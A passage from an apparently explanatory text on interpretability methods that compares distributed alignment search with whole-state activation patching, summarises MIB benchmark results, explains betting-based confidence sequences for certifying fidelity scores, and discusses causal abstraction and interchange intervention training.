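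Learned effects at the 4,300 off-route places were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T. The upper end of the confidence interval for whole-state patching had a median of 0.001 T, so on these inputs the network passes almost nothing from these places to the output.

The last part of the test repeats the learned patch with every later attention pattern frozen at its values from the base run. The patch then cannot change where later heads attend, so it can affect the output only through the information those heads copy and the neurons that process it.

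| Effect, summed over places | Share that freezing attention removes |
|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 0.10 |
| Learned directions | 0.39 |
| Learned directions, excess over the whole state | 0.58 |
| Learned directions, off-route places only | 0.75 |

At "cherished", freezing attention reduced the learned effect from 0.86 T to 0.09 T, about the same as whole-state patching. Patching along the learned direction had made later heads attend more to the verb than whole-state patching does. This can happen when a head responds to a direction that the change in input does not affect. Patching along a direction between that one and the one the input does change moves the state along both, which raises the head's attention to the verb.

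A map of DAS effects therefore shows where a researcher can change the output, and whole-state patching is needed to show where the network itself passes the information on. The off-route label may be wrong for an effect that the network spreads over three regions, because the reference patches only the last token of a region and at most one other region. Freezing attention doesn't expose every excess either, since it removed none at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

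*Whose Effect Is It?* describes a disagreement among researchers about what such effects mean. Makelov and colleagues call some of them illusions because the patch activates a pathway that the input leaves dormant. Wu and colleagues reply that these effects may reveal latent causal structure. Component c supports both readings. Patching q alone creates a state that no input produces, so the resulting effect is a misleading account of the present computation. But the same state would arise if retraining the model weakened r.

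### What the MIB benchmark compares

One part of the MIB benchmark ranks methods by how well they locate the variables of a given simpler model. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose that a language model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Patching each of these variables should have a different effect. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, while the source question labels them K to N and its right answer is second. Patching the position from the source run into the base run should produce "B", while patching the letter should produce "L".

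They compared DAS with swapping the whole vector and with methods that learn only which of a fixed set of features to swap. The fixed features were neurons (single coordinates of the activations), principal components or sparse autoencoder features. The table gives interchange accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. In the last column, the variable is the digit carried when adding two-digit numbers.

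| What the method swaps | Answer letter | Answer position | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace (DAS) | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best in every column on average. Autoencoder features did worse than plain neurons here and in most of the other comparisons. The poor results for principal components may come from the small dataset of about 100 multiple-choice questions.

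Given the inflated effects above, some of DAS's lead may come from its objective. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, an excess in effect often came with an excess in accuracy. At 8,800 of the 16,489 places where the learned effect was larger, accuracy was also significantly higher, and the medians for those 16,489 places were 0.33 and 0.16. However, the whole vector is a poor reference for the answer position, because it may also carry the letter, and swapping both should fail the test. A part of the vector can therefore do better than the whole by separating the two variables. The benchmark scores don't show how much of DAS's lead comes from this separation and how much from its objective.

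Every method gives weak results for the carried digit. Half of the tests used a random source problem, so the swap should change the output only half the time. The other half used source problems for which the swap should always change the output. A component with no effect would therefore score about 25 per cent. The averages in Gemma-2-2B were 29 to 33 per cent, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. They suggest that the models may not have a carried-digit variable, or may represent it in a nonlinear way that none of these methods can capture.

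### How certain a fidelity score is

These accuracies are estimates from a finite sample of interventions. Asiaee developed certified interventional fidelity to show how uncertain such estimates are. If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, a simple bound puts the true average within

√( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any score between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.05, it takes 738 runs to get within 0.05. The bound fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good.

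Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often the researcher looks. One way to construct it uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each candidate value m for the rate of disagreement between the network and the simpler model. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and after n runs has

capital = product over runs t of ( 1 + λₜ (Zₜ − m) )

where Zₜ is 1 if the outputs disagree on run t and 0 if they agree, and λₜ is a bet chosen before the run. If m is the true rate, the capital has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore rule out every m for which it does. At the largest bet Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the capital against m = 0.1 by 1.05, so 62 agreements in a row are enough to rule out a disagreement rate of 10 per cent.

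The simplified digit-recognition network with 256 hidden units agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time under mild swaps. The betting method needed 64 runs to certify an accuracy of at least 90 per cent, while the simple bound, adjusted for repeated checking, needed 1,141. Under severe swaps, two simplified networks differed by 0.033. The margin of error was 0.067 under the simple bound and 0.016 under the betting method, so only the betting method showed a real difference.

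Researchers can also look for failures by sampling the interventions most likely to cause them. To ensure the average still estimates the original quantity, the method weights each result by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the actual sampling. This sampling was better for finding failures than for certifying good networks, and it increased the runs needed for the 256-unit network from 64 to 131.

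The same method works for patching scores. Asiaee restored sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and measured what share of the correct name's lead returned.

| Heads restored | Share recovered | Runs to certify at least 0.90 | Runs to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

Three heads recover almost as much as thirteen, so high recovery doesn't show that a set contains all the heads involved. The score also caps recovery at 100 per cent, which would hide the kind of excess that learned directions produce.

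Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from choosing a quantity that captures the causal structure of interest, and the method helps only with estimation. In the five-component network, more runs would strengthen the evidence that q matches S but would not show whether the network uses q in that way.

### What an abstraction provides and what it requires

An importance score measures how large a component's effect is, while an abstraction also describes what the effect is. In the multiple-choice example, swapping a component that carries the position might change the answer as often as swapping one that carries the letter, so both would get the same importance score. The abstraction predicts which letter each swap will produce.

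The simpler model also predicts the result of combined interventions. At x = 1, the single-ablation scores of a, b and e add up to only 1, but removing all three lowers the output by 2. The simpler model predicts this drop because removing all three sets P and S to 0. A researcher could measure the joint score of a and b instead, but would need a separate measurement for every combination of interest. A correct simpler model predicts the effect of intervening on any combination of its variables.

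MIB gives mixed evidence on how well single scores predict combined effects in larger models. In the small model with a known IOI circuit, patching each connection separately scored only 0.28 at identifying the circuit's connections, below the 0.44 for random scores. In ordinary models, the circuits it found had an error of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons for the poor results: they used fewer examples because the method is slow, and the effects of single ablations may not predict joint ones. The second can't be the whole explanation, because gradient approximations also score each connection separately, and the best of them reached 0.81 on the known circuit and an error of 0.01 in Qwen-2.5.

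Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis about what the network computes. A researcher can compute an ablation score for every neuron in an unfamiliar network without one, but interchange accuracy is undefined until someone has proposed a simpler model. A poor result is also harder to interpret, because the simpler model may be wrong or the researcher may have aligned its variables with the wrong components.

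Any group of components could correspond to a variable, so there are far too many possible alignments to test. The Stanford AI Lab narrows the search with probes and with attribution scores, which can rule out components that seem to contribute nothing. The test then depends partly on the scores it is meant to improve on. For example, the gradients for a and b are zero at x = 1, so a researcher who screened components by gradient at that input would discard the two that carry P.

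Learning the alignment avoids this screening, but the map between network and model must then be restricted. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if the map can take any form. Requiring a linear map, as DAS does, rules out the most extreme cases, though the inflated effects show that even a match along a single direction can be misleading.

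Researchers who can still train the network can instead build the alignment into it. In interchange intervention training, they train the network on both ordinary examples and patched runs, using the simpler model's output as the correct answer for each patched run. The adding network, for example, would learn to output 14 when the chosen neuron takes its value from (4, 5, 6) during a run on (1, 3, 5). Researchers then do not need to search for the first sum in the network.
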